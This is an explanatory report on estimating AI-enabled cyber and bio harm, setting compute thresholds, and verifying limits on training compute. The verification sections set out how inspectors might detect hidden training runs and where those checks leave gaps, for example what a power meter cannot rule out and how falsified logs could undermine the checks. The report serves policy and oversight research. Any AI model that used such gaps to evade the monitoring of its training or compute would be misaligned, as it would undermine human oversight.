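When Murray and colleagues compared averages, they found that the AI of late 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for amateur phishing. The first two rows don't measure AI's effect, because the $102 million is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution. That distribution's tail reaches into the billions, so its average is well above its peak.

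The nine human experts expected much more uplift in the ransomware scenario than the simulated experts did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The two groups' probability estimates differed by only 6% on average. They disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage from each attack, where the simulated experts' estimates were sometimes 70% lower. Both groups used the same scenario, formula and benchmark scores, so the result depended on who interpreted the scores, and more precise testing on the same benchmarks wouldn't have narrowed the gap.

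Estimated harm rose in all but two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, where it fell. The simulated experts reasoned partly that AI tools hinder highly skilled attackers, which is at least conceivable for the models of 2025. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, and cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. Some of the apparent fall is therefore an artefact. These results support SaferAI's advice against using its numbers directly for decisions.

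Comparisons between steps within one scenario may be more reliable, because an error that affects every step equally cancels out. In the humans' estimates for ransomware, for example, attackers without AI have more trouble gaining administrator rights than moving through the network afterwards. With the AI of late 2025, they have more trouble moving through the network. A company deciding where to strengthen its defences could use this comparison even if the total is wrong by a factor of five.

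### From a benchmark score to harm

Step 5 is the weak point because both benchmarks test technical hacking, and some of the factors have little to do with hacking. The paper ties the ransom negotiation to Cybench because its cryptography puzzles might indicate how well attackers can lock files, but acknowledges that the size of a ransom probably has little to do with either benchmark. Neither benchmark tests persuasion, which is central to phishing, the scenario with the largest estimated uplift from late-2025 AI. The simulated experts based that estimate on their general beliefs about how good AI is at writing personalized emails, and used the benchmark score as little more than a label for an AI system from about that time.

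Jackson and colleagues find a similar problem in developers' published thresholds for cyber risk, many of which rely solely on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios. They favour the same kind of probability model as SaferAI, but want it to use more kinds of evidence, such as specialists' attempts to break an AI model's safeguards.

In an online discussion of SaferAI's work, one commenter argued that benchmark scores are weak evidence of what a model like Claude Mythos Preview would do in the world. He would rather show experts the model, or a full account of its abilities, and ask them directly to estimate the yearly damage. They could then allow for effects the formula leaves out. For example, far more people will try an attack if it becomes very profitable, and victims will spend more on defence if they lose enough money. He also gave little weight to the fact that experts find it easier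 to agree on narrow questions. If they agree on every narrow question and still disagree about the total, they must disagree about the formula, which the organizers chose.

SaferAI replied that experts had found narrow questions easier to think about, and that older research on eliciting probabilities supports breaking questions down. People asked one broad question may picture different scenarios without realizing it, so their answers aren't comparable. A single total doesn't show which step is responsible for the risk. But SaferAI accepted much of the criticism. It called the reliance on two benchmarks probably the main limitation, agreed that the models don't capture how attackers and defenders react to each other, and said it was unclear whether the gains from narrow questions remain once the answers are multiplied together. It hopes to try both methods and use the broad estimates to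 correct the detailed ones.

Nobody has yet checked either approach's estimates against real losses. The two approaches gave similar figures in the worm survey, but that was a small pilot. SaferAI's approach requires less access to the model, since its experts needed only a published score. The critic's experts would need to see the model or read a full account of it, and if the model is unreleased, they would have to rely on the developer for either.

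SaferAI also assumes that attackers can use an AI system's full capabilities, because people keep finding ways around safeguards. If safeguards improve, the formula will need another factor for the chance of getting past them. Outsiders can partly estimate that chance by attacking the public version of a model, but only the developer knows how many attempts it has blocked.

### Two checks from biology

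*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about human-caused epidemics. The median expert put the yearly risk of one that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. That increase equals at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

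The experts expected models to match the virologists around 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* found that OpenAI's o3 already had. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, before the study was published, so the forecast was about five years too late. Testing a model that was already on sale was enough to reveal the error.

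Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the risk had already risen to 1.5%. But someone who expects a capability in 2030 may also be picturing what else AI could do by then, and might give a lower figure on learning that the capability had arrived early. The test score showed that the condition had been met, but not whether it had been met in the circumstances the experts had assumed.

A randomized trial comes closer to measuring that. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from genetic material. One group could use mid-2025 language models, and the other had only ordinary internet resources. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group, and independent judges assessed the results.

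In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without them. That is about four people against five, too few to show much either way. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks. In a pooled analysis that they had not planned in advance, the researchers estimated that the models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have done anything from cutting success by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

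The 1.4 in the invented example is the same size. If it had this interval, the range around the $25.2 million estimate would be about $13 million to $47 million. A trial with 153 people therefore replaces a guess with a measurement, but narrows the range of $18 million to $54 million very little.

The trial is also evidence against estimating harm directly from benchmark scores. Models of that generation could match specialists on written questions, but they gave novices at most modest help with lab work. A written test doesn't show whether a novice knows what to ask a model or can carry out the procedure it describes. The trial didn't test trained biologists, who might benefit more.

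*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI report, avoids part of this problem by starting from people's performance. It considers how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become if AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza. A trial can measure such an increase, whereas someone would first have to translate a benchmark score into one. Estimating the remaining steps, from making a virus to causing an epidemic, still depends on judgement.

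Forecasters also predicted the trial's outcome before they saw it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology. Knowing about viruses evidently wasn't enough to predict how much a chatbot helps a beginner. After seeing the result, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, and their estimates moved closer together.

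The forecasters also said that if a future trial found fivefold uplift, the risk of an outbreak would double. In a model that simply multiplies its factors, like SaferAI's, multiplying the chance of success by five multiplies the harm by five. One possible explanation for the difference is that novices like those in the trial account for a quarter of the risk, so the total doubles when that quarter grows fivefold and the rest stays the same. Another is that laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles. Neither the trial nor a better benchmark can show which explanation is right.

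No one appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models by early October of that year. Anyone estimating the uplift from a current model has to start from a result more than a year old and guess how much has changed since.

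## Can compute thresholds be set from public data?

A model's capabilities can be tested only after it has been trained. Lawmakers who wanted duties to apply earlier chose training compute as the trigger, because a developer can calculate it before training begins. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Its provider then has extra duties to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers above it had to report their training plans, their protections for the model's weights and their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

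Public data were good enough for choosing these two thresholds, but they show whether a particular model exceeds a threshold only if the model's compute is far above or below it.

### Why compute?

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, compare compute with other possible triggers. A developer might be able to lower its model's score on a benchmark without making the model much less useful, but using less compute generally makes the model worse. The number of users, another possible trigger, is unknown until after release. A compute threshold also spares small companies, because training cost rises with compute. They estimate that a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, at $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. A cloud company can also measure how much computing a customer uses without seeing the model or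 its data.

Compute thresholds rely on a chain of correlations between compute and risk. More compute lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Lower loss tends to go with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities with greater risk. The link between compute and loss is the best measured of these. Capabilities can jump while loss falls smoothly, and risk also depends on attackers and defences, as in GovAI's worm model. For these reasons, Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

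Some proposals would use a compute threshold only to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and let evaluations decide which safeguards each model needs. The EU similarly requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks, although that number doesn't mark the point where harm begins. It makes sense to set a compute threshold low, because making a developer pay for some unnecessary tests on a harmless model is better than having no requirement to examine a dangerous one.

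### The origin of the two numbers

In 2023 nobody knew how much compute it takes to make a model dangerous, and Heim and Koessler still described the uncertainty as high a year later. But outsiders could estimate the size of existing models. OpenAI had withheld the figure for GPT-4, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that each GPT model had used roughly a hundred times more compute than the one before, and that a GPT-5 on the same trend would have needed about 10^27 operations. Dividing by that factor puts GPT-4 near 10^25. According to *Neu: GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article on the German site digital-magazin.de, the Commission places models of the GPT-4 and Gemini class in the same range, though again without official figures. The EU's threshold was therefore close to the compute used for the largest models of 2023, and the American threshold was about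 ten times the EU's.

Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year, which gave a rough idea of when models would reach the higher threshold of 10^26. At that rate, a tenfold increase from GPT-4, released in March 2023, would take 20 months and arrive in November 2024. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), posted in February 2025, reported no known model above 10^26, so this projection would have been slightly early. Even if GPT-4 had used twice the estimated compute, models would have reached the threshold only six months sooner.

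Internal information could have helped with the harder question of how much compute it takes before models become dangerous. A developer that runs the same hacking or biology tests on a series of increasingly large models can see roughly how much compute went into the smallest one that passed. Outsiders could not do this for closed models whose size they didn't know. But the developer's estimate would also have gone out of date whenever training methods improved.

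### The thresholds in force

The EU's figure dates from 2023 and has attracted a lot of criticism since. Article 51 of the Act (ai-act-law.eu) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that the Commission had not committed to one, and that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the following months.

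Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that the July 2026 changes did not suspend the duties on general-purpose models, so the 10^25 threshold appears to have still applied when the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) explains that the Commission can now fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. California's SB 53 also uses the American executive order's threshold of 10^26, so that figure remains in law even though the order has ended.

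*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a proposal to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 as well. Assessing it requires knowing which models fall between the current and proposed thresholds and whether any of them are dangerous. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is in that range, and anyone can download and test it. For closed models in the range, outsiders must rely on published test results and whatever they can learn from the public version.

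Heim and Koessler give reasons for moving a threshold in either direction. One reason to lower it is that better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute. Evidence that the covered models pose little risk would be a reason to raise it. Falling compute prices are another, because they would bring small companies under a rule written for large ones. Computing power per dollar has doubled about every two years, so a training run that costs $7 million today might cost half as much in two years.

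### Estimating compute from size and data

If a developer discloses a model's size and the amount of text it trained on, anyone can estimate the compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model learns, and tokens are the pieces of text it reads, often parts of words. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta reported training it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

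6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

The Austrian regulator RTR gives the same figure, according to the digital-magazin.de article. This is almost four times the EU's threshold and well under half of 10^26. Meta's numbers would have to be badly wrong for the model to fall on the other side of either threshold.

### Estimating compute from hardware

Developers of closed models rarely disclose both size and data, so outsiders have to fall back on the hardware:

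training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful work. It is well below 100% because they spend a lot of time waiting for data or for each other.

Suppose a hypothetical training run uses 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, which is roughly an H100's speed with 16-bit numbers. Together the chips can perform 10^20 operations per second. Ansari notes that this was also the size above which the executive order required cloud companies to report a cluster, if its network was fast enough. Suppose an outsider knows only that utilization was between 25% and 50% and that the run lasted between 60 and 120 days. Sixty days is about 5.2 million seconds, so the lowest estimate is 10^20 × 0.25 × 5.2 million, or 1.3 × 10^26 operations, and the highest is four times that.

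| Chips | Lowest estimate (25%, 60 days) | Highest estimate (50%, 120 days) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 5.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 30,000 | 0.4 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Unclear |
| 3,000 | 0.4 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | Unclear | No |

An outsider can classify the largest run without the developer's help. For the run on 30,000 chips, one or two more facts would be enough. At 40% utilization, these chips reach 10^26 operations after 96 days, so someone who knew the utilization would only need to know whether the run lasted longer than that.

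In each row the highest estimate is four times the lowest. A regulator can use an estimate this wide to classify a run only if the estimate's midpoint is more than a factor of two above or below the threshold. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, the leading developer's runs will pass through this uncertain range in about a year. Other developers' runs will reach it later, so a regulator will usually have some unclear cases.

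### Counting chips from above

Outsiders can estimate the number of chips in a data center partly from satellite images. Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps a public database of large AI data centers, and its *Methodology* explains how it estimates their size. AI chips give off so much heat that most sites need cooling equipment outside the building or on the roof, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch's staff count the cooling units and their fans, then use the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and from that how much power the computers can draw. They infer the type of chip from who owns the site and which chips that company was acquiring at the time, then divide the total power by the power each chip needs.

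Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at one Google building in Omaha, which implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow stated in a permit converts to almost exactly the same figure. Permits often list a site's backup generators too, which gives another estimate of its peak demand. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch found six sources, with estimates ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building.

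In theory, the cooling estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, but where Epoch had another figure for comparison, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of it. Epoch thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. It had adjusted the model using the same comparison figures, so the model may do worse on new sites. Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. When Epoch mistook condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site, it got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for one building. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans to count. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch's published method does not explain in detail how to analyze the images, which makes the work harder for others to repeat.

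If the count of 100,000 chips in the invented example could be off by a factor of 1.4, the range would widen to between 0.9 and 7.3 × 10^26. The lowest estimate, just under 10^26, assumes that the chip count, utilization and duration are all at their minimum, and it is still far above the EU's threshold. The number format adds more uncertainty, because an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Epoch believes most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers, but an outsider usually can't confirm this for a particular run.

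Chip sales can be used to estimate how much the database misses. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* estimates how many chips each company has sold, mostly from revenue and public statements, with the most confidence for Nvidia and the least for Amazon's Trainium chips. Based on those totals, Epoch thinks its database covers about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. A training run just above the EU's threshold could easily take place in a data center that the database misses. Between 2,000 and 4,000 of the invented chips could reach 10^25 operations in 120 days, and if they needed as much power as H100s, they would draw about 3 to 6 megawatts. Epoch says it is more likely to miss data centers under 100 megawatts.

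### A chip count doesn't reveal a training run

The largest sites are easy to find, but their size is weak evidence of whether a run there crossed a threshold. Epoch AI's *Data centers* ranks SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis first, with the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. Using 8-bit numbers at 25% utilization, it could perform 10^26 operations in under two days. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of that capacity, which is still equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, the number of chips in the invented run.

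Totals for whole companies have the same limitation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. The estimate starts from a power figure that OpenAI published, and a separate calculation from its reported spending on cloud computing gives 1.64 million. The evidence on Anthropic is poorer. An OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's capacity at about three quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year.

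A fleet like OpenAI's could perform about 3 to 5 × 10^28 operations in a year at 25 to 50% of its peak speed. A training run of 10^26 operations would use less than half a percent of that, so even an exact total wouldn't show whether the run had happened.

Epoch AI often can't tell who is using a data center. Its *Google Omaha* entry names Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative. Training runs can also span several sites. *GPT 4.5*, a page on Glenn Lockwood's website, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that no single cluster had enough compute to train that model. An estimate of the run based on one building would have been too low.

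### GPT-5 and the division of compute

A developer uses computing power for at least four things. In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Experiments help the developer decide what to train next, and inference means running finished models for users. Outsiders learn how a developer divides its compute among these uses only when someone leaks or publishes the information. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes from media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Experiments count towards neither threshold, so a large fleet of chips doesn't imply an equally large training run.

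The division also affects how useful a threshold is. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. Until recently, developers had typically spent about a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on everything after it. Around September 2024, new reinforcement learning methods let developers cut pretraining compute by roughly a factor of ten and get the same performance. OpenAI applied these methods to a smaller model, probably because applying them at GPT-4.5's size would have taken too much time and too many experiments. Including experiments, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 did.

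Suppose an older model used 10^26 operations for pretraining and 10^24 afterwards, or 1.01 × 10^26 in total. By Epoch's rough estimate, a newer model could match it with 10^25 for pretraining and the same 10^24 afterwards, or 1.1 × 10^25 in total. A rule set at 10^26 would cover the older model but not the newer one, although they are equally capable. The EU's rule would cover both, though the newer model would barely exceed its threshold.

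Heim and Koessler had partly allowed for this. They cited estimates that improvements after pretraining can be equivalent to using 5 to 20 times as much compute, and suggested accounting for them when setting the threshold. But they expected the connection between compute and risk to weaken gradually, and a tenfold saving in compute within months of their paper fits that expectation poorly.

A threshold can still work as a filter if it is well below the training compute of the models that worry people. It will then also cover many weaker models, which critics of the EU's threshold complain about. Raising that threshold to 10^26 would remove most of the margin, and the example of the two models is a good reason to add a second criterion if it is raised. Heim and Koessler suggest capability evaluations or the number of users as that criterion.

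Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on which operations count. A recital to the AI Act includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to pretraining compute. This was reasonable in early 2024 but is much less so now. Epoch cites an estimate that compute for reinforcement learning could grow tenfold every four months, though not for much more than another year. At that rate, reinforcement learning that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months.

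A model trained with 7 × 10^24 operations of pretraining and 5 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning would be below the EU's threshold if only pretraining counted, but above it under the recital. A perfect measurement based on the run's electricity use would give the total, 1.2 × 10^25, but not how much of it was pretraining. The formula based on model size and data would usually leave out the reinforcement learning, because the tokens that developers disclose are usually the ones used in pretraining.

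Epoch raises a harder case, in which a large model writes training text for a small one. Counting the compute used to train the large model could put the small one far above a threshold it would otherwise never reach. Even with better data, lawmakers would still have to decide whether to count that compute. Usually only the developer has the figures needed to apply either rule, and Ansari found that neither the EU nor the US had set up an independent technical way to check what developers report.

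## Can outsiders design ways to verify limits on compute?

A limit on training compute achieves little if nobody can tell when a developer exceeds it. Verification means checking an operator's claims about how it uses its compute without relying on its word. The best evidence would be the model's weights, the training data and the code, but the operator most wants to keep these secret. An inspector therefore has to find out whether a forbidden training run took place while learning as little else as possible.

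Most current designs go back to Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). As Ansari describes it, software built into each chip would periodically save a copy of the model's weights and compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the copy does. The chip would store the hash or send it to a server that the inspectors trust. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, but it stops the operator from later claiming that the chip held different ones. Inspectors would then pick some of the chips and check their logs against the operator's account of its training.

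Inspectors wouldn't have to check many chips. If 1% of a site's chips took part in a forbidden run and inspectors examine 300 at random, the chance of picking at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The chance is nearly the same whether the site has 10,000 chips or a million. But this assumes that nobody has falsified the chips' logs, so a lot depends on how well the chips resist tampering.

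Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four parts. Inspectors have to confirm that declared models came from the computing the operator describes, and that those models have the properties the rules require. They also have to confirm that known data centers did nothing undeclared and that nobody has hidden ones. Drawing on the literature and 18 expert interviews, the report proposes six layers of verification:

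1. security functions built into AI chips
2. devices that intercept the data passing between chips
3. sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use
4. whistleblower programs
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence work

Each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself, so one could fail without ruining the system. The three layers that rely on people need no new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers solve a list of open problems.

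### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centers. Owners would report how many AI chips they have and where. Inspectors would visit, look for a random sample of the listed chips, and perhaps leave cameras behind. New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. Millions of older chips are already in use, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them. Outsiders can work out the rules for a registry without running any experiments, but putting it into practice requires production records from the manufacturers and access to the data centers.

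*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed agreements and examines how small a facility could get before each kind of measure stopped working. Tracking new chips and monitoring known sites still work fairly well for small facilities, because inspectors deal with each chip individually. As facilities shrink, finding hidden sites is the first measure to fail. Satellite images reliably reveal facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. An image classifier cited in the paper found every site in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. This is a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

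At 40% utilization, 10,000 H100s could perform 10^25 operations in about a month and 10^26 in under ten months. Satellite images and Epoch AI's database of data centers can therefore miss runs near the EU's threshold. Ownership records help but are incomplete. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that regulators can't rely only on spotting large clusters, and recommends combining chip registries with whistleblower programs and inspections.

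Timing signals to a chip could also help verify its location. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run over several years. The weak point is the secret key that identifies the chip, because anyone who extracted it could answer in the chip's place. Nvidia's H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart could not establish how well Nvidia had protected it against a state with physical access to the chip.

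### Accounting for the chips' time

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can investigate how the chips have been used. In what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a data center records all its jobs and inspectors verify as many of the entries as they can. The operator then has to show that the unverified hours are too few for a forbidden run.

Inspectors have little margin for error at a large site. In 30 days, 100,000 chips accumulate 72 million chip-hours. If inspectors verify 95% of them, 3.6 million remain unverified. At the speed and utilization used above, that is enough for about 5 × 10^24 operations a month, half the EU's threshold.

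Inspectors can verify an entry by re-running part of it. They take a saved copy of the weights, train it briefly on the data the operator says it used, and check whether they get the next saved copy. They need somewhere to do this without leaking the operator's secrets. In theory, a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could replace the re-run. Shavit judged such proofs too inefficient for training runs of this size and proposed a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart call a trusted cluster "a tall order". The parties would have to agree to build one and probably pay for it, but it wouldn't require a new discovery about AI.

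Researchers can test re-running on small models. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional demands to replay part of its training. Liu and Sharma tried this on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters and report little extra work for the trainer. Checking more raises the probability of rejecting a false record. But they designed the method for checking scientific claims, and a government with billions to spend would be much harder to catch than a researcher who exaggerates. Baker and colleagues still list detecting records made to pass a partial re-run as an open problem.

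### Limiting the connections between chips

Chips that train a model together usually exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a chip answering a user's question only has to receive and send some text. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest that operators divide their chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything outside. The groups could still serve finished models to the public, but they could not efficiently combine for a large training run. Inspectors would check the equipment without having to see any code.

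The principle can be worked out on paper, but choosing the limit takes measurements. Ansari found no quantitative analysis of a limit that would prevent frontier training and still allow ordinary scientific computing. Outsiders could start on this by using rented servers and an open model to measure how much each limit slows training and other work. The limit will need updating because newer training methods need less communication. Data-center operators would have to install the limits and let inspectors monitor them.

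### Sensors outside the chip

External sensors are useful because their readings don't pass through any hardware or software the operator controls. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The AI workloads all used a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Kimpson fitted a detector to recordings of permitted work only, so that it would flag anything that looked different.

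The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in several ways. When run continuously, it caught all 188 hidden episodes in the test, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Earlier detectors, which had learned from examples of forbidden training, did much worse against some disguises they hadn't seen.

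Kimpson's test on one chip produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours, which is too little evidence for a reliable rate. If the rate held, a site with 100,000 chips, each with its own probe, would have more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors might ignore alarms that only one chip raises, but a test on one chip can't show how well that would work. Kimpson also didn't test an operator who adapts to the detector. The method depends on a clean recording of permitted work, made on the operator's own chips. Leaving out a permitted job usually causes constant alarms, which the inspector will notice, but a contaminated recording can make the monitor miss training without any sign of trouble.

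### How much computation can a power meter rule out?

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, studied how well electricity use reveals the amount of computation at a site, and got a much less encouraging result than the work on recognizing training. Every operation uses energy, so a site's electricity use puts some limit on its computing. But the energy per operation on an Nvidia A100 ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the number format. If the declared work could have used anything from 50 to 100 kilowatt-hours and the meter reads 100, an inspector can't tell whether that work used all of the electricity or only half.

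Kimpson and colleagues express this uncertainty as β, the largest amount of hidden computation that the power reading can't exclude. It is a fraction of what the chip could have done in the same period, running nonstop in the declared number format. β is the smaller of two limits:

energy limit = [h × (r_high − r_low) + u] ÷ r_hidden

capacity limit = (1 − h) × γ

Here h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. A declared operation plausibly uses between r_low and r_high of energy, and r_hidden is the least that an undeclared one could plausibly use. The uncertainty in the chip's energy use for anything other than computing, divided by its full capacity, is u. Some number formats run faster than the declared one, and γ is the ratio of the speeds. The capacity limit applies because a fully occupied chip has no time for other work.

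The measured values were 2.19 pJ for r_high, 1.10 pJ for r_low and 0.51 pJ for r_hidden, and u works out at about 0.13 pJ. With γ at 2, the worst case is at h = 0.42, where the two limits meet. The energy limit is then (0.42 × 1.09 + 0.13) ÷ 0.51, or about 1.16, and the capacity limit is 0.58 × 2, also 1.16. The meter therefore can't rule out hidden work equal to about 1.16 times the most the chip could have done in the declared format.

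This figure assumes that nobody has tampered with the meter and that the declared work really ran. A power meter can't confirm that the work ran, so inspectors would still have to re-run work or find some other proof. The figure of 1.16 also assumes that inspectors can check the number format.

The true worst case may be lower, because the formula combines several unfavourable values that might never occur together. But it can't be lower than 0.41, since Kimpson and colleagues demonstrated that much hidden computation in runs that the energy test didn't flag. They then calculated how far β would fall if the inspector knew more. Each row of this table keeps the knowledge from the rows above it:

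| What the inspector knows besides the power reading | β |
| --- | --- |
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| That any hidden work costs at least as much energy per operation as two workloads measured in the study | 0.071 |
| That the chip was in use throughout, which narrows the uncertainty about its other energy use | 0.059 |

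The big improvements are hard to get. The second row requires the inspector to know the chip's clock speed, and no method of observing it is ready for use. Without the clock speed, re-running the work leaves β at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues also assumed that the inspector's hardware would match the operator's to within 0.05 picojoules per operation. They found close agreement among A100s but did not compare different kinds of chip. The third row depends on an assumption about what the operator would want to hide, and no sensor can check that assumption.

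Even a bound of 0.059 would leave room for a lot of unexplained computation at a large site. If it applied to 100,000 chips that each perform up to 10^15 operations per second, the unexplained 5.9% could reach 10^25 operations in 20 days. However, the study's bound covers only one chip, and extending it to a whole facility is an unsolved problem. On this evidence, a power meter is useful as one check among several but is a poor way to enforce a compute limit by itself.

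### Functions built into the hardware

The H100 already has counters that track operations, memory use and power. Nvidia designed them for debugging, and they are accessible through the chip's firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against an operator determined to cheat. One of the stronger designs that exist on paper would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each of which disables part of the chip when its permission to operate runs out. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so all 10,000 would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

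Another design, FlexHEG, puts a separate secure processor beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if someone tries to open it. The processor could count operations, record what the chip holds in memory or control which other chips it communicates with. Some versions would fit chips already in use. Outsiders could build and attack prototypes of the processor, since open designs for secure chips are available. Changes to the AI chip itself would have to come from the chipmaker. Each side in an agreement would also want proof that nobody had built in a backdoor.

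Hardware can also protect the operator. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a processor that runs approved code without letting outsiders read the data. An inspector could use one to test a model without seeing its weights. Citing earlier work, Ansari reports that the versions on AI chips did not yet support jobs running on several chips at once, while frontier training uses thousands.

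### Where the readiness estimates differ

Scher and Thiergart's 2025 survey and Ansari's 2026 survey both estimate how close these mechanisms are to use. Ansari's ratings, from most to least ready, are "currently deployable", "near-term" (needs engineering work but no basic research), "requires R&D" (plausible but without a working prototype) and "speculative".

| Mechanism | Scher and Thiergart | Ansari |
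| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip registry | Under a year | Near-term |
| Inspections | Possible immediately, given access | Currently deployable |
| Recognizing training from power use and similar signals | Difficult against a state; more feasible with temporary access to code | Deployable with cooperative operators; near-term against evasive ones |
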